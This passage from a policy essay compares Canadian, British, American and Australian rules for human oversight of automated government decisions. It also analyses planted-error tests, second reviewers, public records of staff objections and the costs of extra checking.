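The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments as internal government policy. It is broader than the EU Act in that it covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in decisions about clients, including systems that follow fixed rules. It would therefore cover a new scheme like Robodebt. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision.

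Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that assigns the system an impact level. The table shows the requirements as of April 2024. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out revisions in November of that year.

| Level | Expected impact | Staff training | Expert review | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
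| I | Little or none | None | None | The system alone | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, probably short-term | Documentation | At least one expert | The system alone | No special approval |
| III | High, hard to reverse | Documentation and courses | At least one expert | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

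It is sensible to make the requirements depend on the stakes, but a department that rates its own system too low removes several protections at once. Suspending a benefit might look like a level II decision because the agency can repay the money later, but repayment wouldn't undo the harm to a claimant who had lost her home in the meantime. At level II, the caseworker would get documentation about the score but no training course, and no rule would require a person to make the decision.

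Departments also choose their own reviewers, according to the peer review guide from the Government of Canada (2025). They must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live, so outsiders can at least see whether the review was superficial.

The directive deals with suppliers more directly than the EU articles do. The government must keep the right to test a supplier's software when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and to let outside experts examine it. Such tests could help establish whether a score is wrong for shift workers. The right to test does not include a right to have the software changed, so an agency would still need that in its contract.

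### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. *Humans in the lead* (2026), produced by LOTI, London's innovation office for local government, with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent.

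This gives a department a reason to describe every human check as meaningful, because doing so takes the decision outside these particular safeguards. The claimant gets a proper review if the caseworker examines the file, but if she has 30 seconds and clicks "accept", the claimant may lose a right to contest the decision and get nothing in return. Records of how long she spent and what she opened would help a court tell which happened. LOTI points out that other laws often still require human review or transparency, so the claimant may still have some protection.

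The meaning of "meaningful" human involvement is still unsettled. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys, advises organisations to watch for later regulations that define it. The law firm Burges Salmon cites earlier guidance from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, that human involvement should come after the automated decision and relate to the actual outcome.

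Burges Salmon notes that that guidance is hard to apply to many large systems because they sort cases automatically first. If a system ranks 1,000 applications for a hardship grant and staff read only the top 200, their review comes after the ranking, but the system has in effect refused the other 800 applicants without anyone looking at their cases. The guidance is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that people defer less to advice when they decide before seeing it. An agency could satisfy both by asking staff for a provisional decision before they see the advice and a final one afterwards.

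The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, is advisory. Its ten principles include knowing AI's limitations, having the skills to use it and keeping meaningful human control at the right stages. The Playbook covers generative AI, so it is more relevant to the analyst than the law on automated decisions is.

### American guidance and Australia's promises after Robodebt

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued a memorandum on "high-impact" AI. It gave agencies a year to test such systems, train the people who operate them, arrange human oversight and offer appeals to those affected. Agencies had to stop using systems that did not meet these requirements, unless a senior official granted a waiver. They also had to seek feedback from users, who could include caseworkers.

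However, it defined high-impact AI as systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. An agency could argue that a score is only one of several things its staff consider, which is how Austria's employment service defended its algorithm. Canada's directive avoids this argument by covering any system that assists with a decision.

Australia's Royal Commission recommended a new legal framework for automated decisions in 2023. Departments would explain in plain language where they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. A public body would monitor and audit the systems. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, that November. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies which significant decisions they automate. These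 measures would help claimants and auditors find a fault like income averaging, but they would not have obliged Campbell to answer Taylor's email.

### Ten conditions for an objection to count

The conditions in the table come from the theories, field studies and inquiries described earlier. In the EU column, "binding" means binding from December 2027 unless the cell gives another date. The Canadian column uses the April 2024 text. The British column covers only the law on automated decisions and the regulator's guidance on that law.

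| Condition | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | UK automated-decision law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Binding; a weaker general duty applies now | Binding from level II, with courses from level III | Advisory |
| Access to evidence | Binding for understanding the output; absent for the case file | Binding for documents about the system; absent for the case file | Advisory |
| Time to check | Absent, unless "support" includes it | Absent | Absent |
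| Authority to depart from the advice | Binding | Binding at levels III and IV | Advisory |
| Equal paperwork for accepting and rejecting | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A named recipient for staff objections | Absent within the agency | Absent, though a senior official is responsible for the system | Absent |
| A duty to reply to staff | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Protection from reprisal | Binding now for reports of breaches of the Act | Absent; a separate whistleblowing law covers serious wrongdoing | Absent; a separate whistleblowing law covers some disclosures |
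| Power to pause the system | Binding | Absent | Absent |
| Contracts that allow correction | Absent, though providers must correct systems that break the Act | Binding for testing; absent for correction | Absent |

The three rules mostly cover training and authority, which help an official notice a fault and override a single decision. They include much less that would get the system itself repaired. None of them requires the same paperwork for accepting a recommendation as for rejecting it, so an agency could ask staff for reasons only when they reject one, as the Home Office reportedly does.

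The rules don't require an agency to reply when one of its own officials reports a fault, or set a deadline for a reply, but such a duty would not be hard to write. The preamble to the EU's 2026 amendment has a version of it for regulators. When a national authority asks the EU's AI Office to act against a system the Office supervises, the Office should respond within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act.

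Protection from reprisal also covers less than it appears to. A caseworker who reports that a score breaks the AI Act has legal protection, but her position is weaker if she reports that a lawful score is often wrong. An analyst who thinks a brief frames poverty badly probably does not count as a whistleblower. In the last two cases, staff depend on managers who tolerate ordinary disagreement.

In the table, "absent" means that the text of a rule leaves out a condition, but a government may still meet it in practice. Amsterdam, for example, set up a fault-reporting system for reviewers that no rule in the table would have required.

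### Planted errors

An agency can also use planted errors, suggested earlier as a test of AI literacy, to find out whether its human checks work. Airports already test security staff this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. A benefits agency could create a fictitious claim with a wrong recommendation, then tell the caseworker whether she caught the error.

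Such tests need many cases to measure how well one person catches errors. If a caseworker catches 7 of 10 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. If her team catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60–79%. The results are therefore better suited to judging a team, a screen or a course than to disciplining an individual. The agency would also have to plant unusual but correct recommendations, or someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

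The agency could use planted errors to test whether staff report faults as well as notice them. It could put the same fault in claims that go to ten caseworkers, then measure how long a report takes to reach the unit that runs the model. If eight of them override the score but no report reaches the unit, more training in spotting errors would be a poor use of money.

### A second reviewer

When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example from a camera image, the EU AI Act bars the deployer from acting until at least two competent people have separately confirmed the match. But the Act lets national or EU law waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where two checks would be disproportionate, and those are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

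The effect of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The official in the earlier example judged 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and rejected 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. Suppose an equally good colleague, who makes mistakes independently of her, also reviews them.

| Rule | Wrong outputs put right | Right outputs made wrong | Errors left |
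|---|---|---|---|
| One official can reverse the output | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Either of two officials can reverse it | 84 | 171 | 187 |
| Both must agree to reverse it | 36 | 9 | 73 |

Letting either official reverse the output catches the largest number of wrong recommendations but also leaves the most errors overall. The EU's rule for camera matches takes this approach by letting either reviewer block action. That makes sense if arresting the wrong person is far worse than missing the right one. For ordinary benefit claims, requiring both officials to agree on a reversal would leave fewer errors overall, but 64 of the 100 wrong recommendations would stand.

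These figures assume that the caseworker and the colleague judge the file independently. If the colleague sees the score of 82 and the caseworker's decision before opening the file, the two will tend to make the same mistakes. The Brazilian office's second check has a similar weakness, because the head of the unit knows that someone has already approved the text. A blind review of a random sample would reveal more at a lower cost.

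### A public record of objections

A department could also publish how many objections staff raised about each system, how many it upheld and how long it took to reply. This would provide a count of the objections that departments handled well, which inquiries can't provide. Canadian departments already publish impact assessments and expert reviews before a system starts, so they could add a record of what staff found while using it.

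The record of objections would need some protection against misuse. Details of a fraud check's threshold could help people evade it, and a description of an unusual case could identify a claimant. Managers might discourage objections if a high number looked bad. Publishing the share of objections that received a reasoned answer on time would give them less reason to keep the total low. If a system has no recorded objections, it may be excellent, or its users may have stopped objecting. Planting errors in its advice to see whether users challenge them would help to show which.

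Green objects that oversight can legitimise a system with an unjust purpose, and none of these measures resolves that problem. A published record could show that staff had questioned the purpose, but an elected government would still have to decide whether to keep the system.

### What more checking would cost

If an agency handles 1,000 claims a week and a proper check adds ten minutes to each, it needs about 167 more staff hours a week, the work of four to five full-time employees. If the system flags 100 claims, checking only those would take about 17 hours, but staff would miss any overpayments the system failed to flag.

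Delays also hurt claimants if the agency stops their payments while it reviews a case. In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 flagged households were being paid correctly. Continuing to pay all 100 during a two-week review would protect those 70, but the other 30 would be overpaid for two more weeks, and some of them would later have to repay the extra money.

More discretion can make decisions less consistent. If one caseworker overrides high scores for shift workers and her colleague does not, two claimants with identical files will get different results. In Allegheny County, a default that was hard to override seems to have reduced differences between screeners. Escalation can avoid the problem, because a corrected score applies to every shift worker.

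Overrides can also make decisions worse, as they did for most of the American bail judges, and the EU gives officials the right to disregard an output regardless of how well they override. If an agency keeps records of how well its officials override, it could use Article 26's competence requirement to choose overseers based on those records.

Pausing a system is the riskiest of these powers. If any caseworker could switch off the score for the whole country, one mistaken objection could leave thousands of claims waiting. Reserving that power for the head of the agency would mean every layer of management has to accept the objection first. An agency could instead let the unit that runs the model suspend the score for one group, such as claimants on irregular shifts, while it tests the complaint. Staff would decide that group's claims without the score for a few weeks and handle all others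 as usual.
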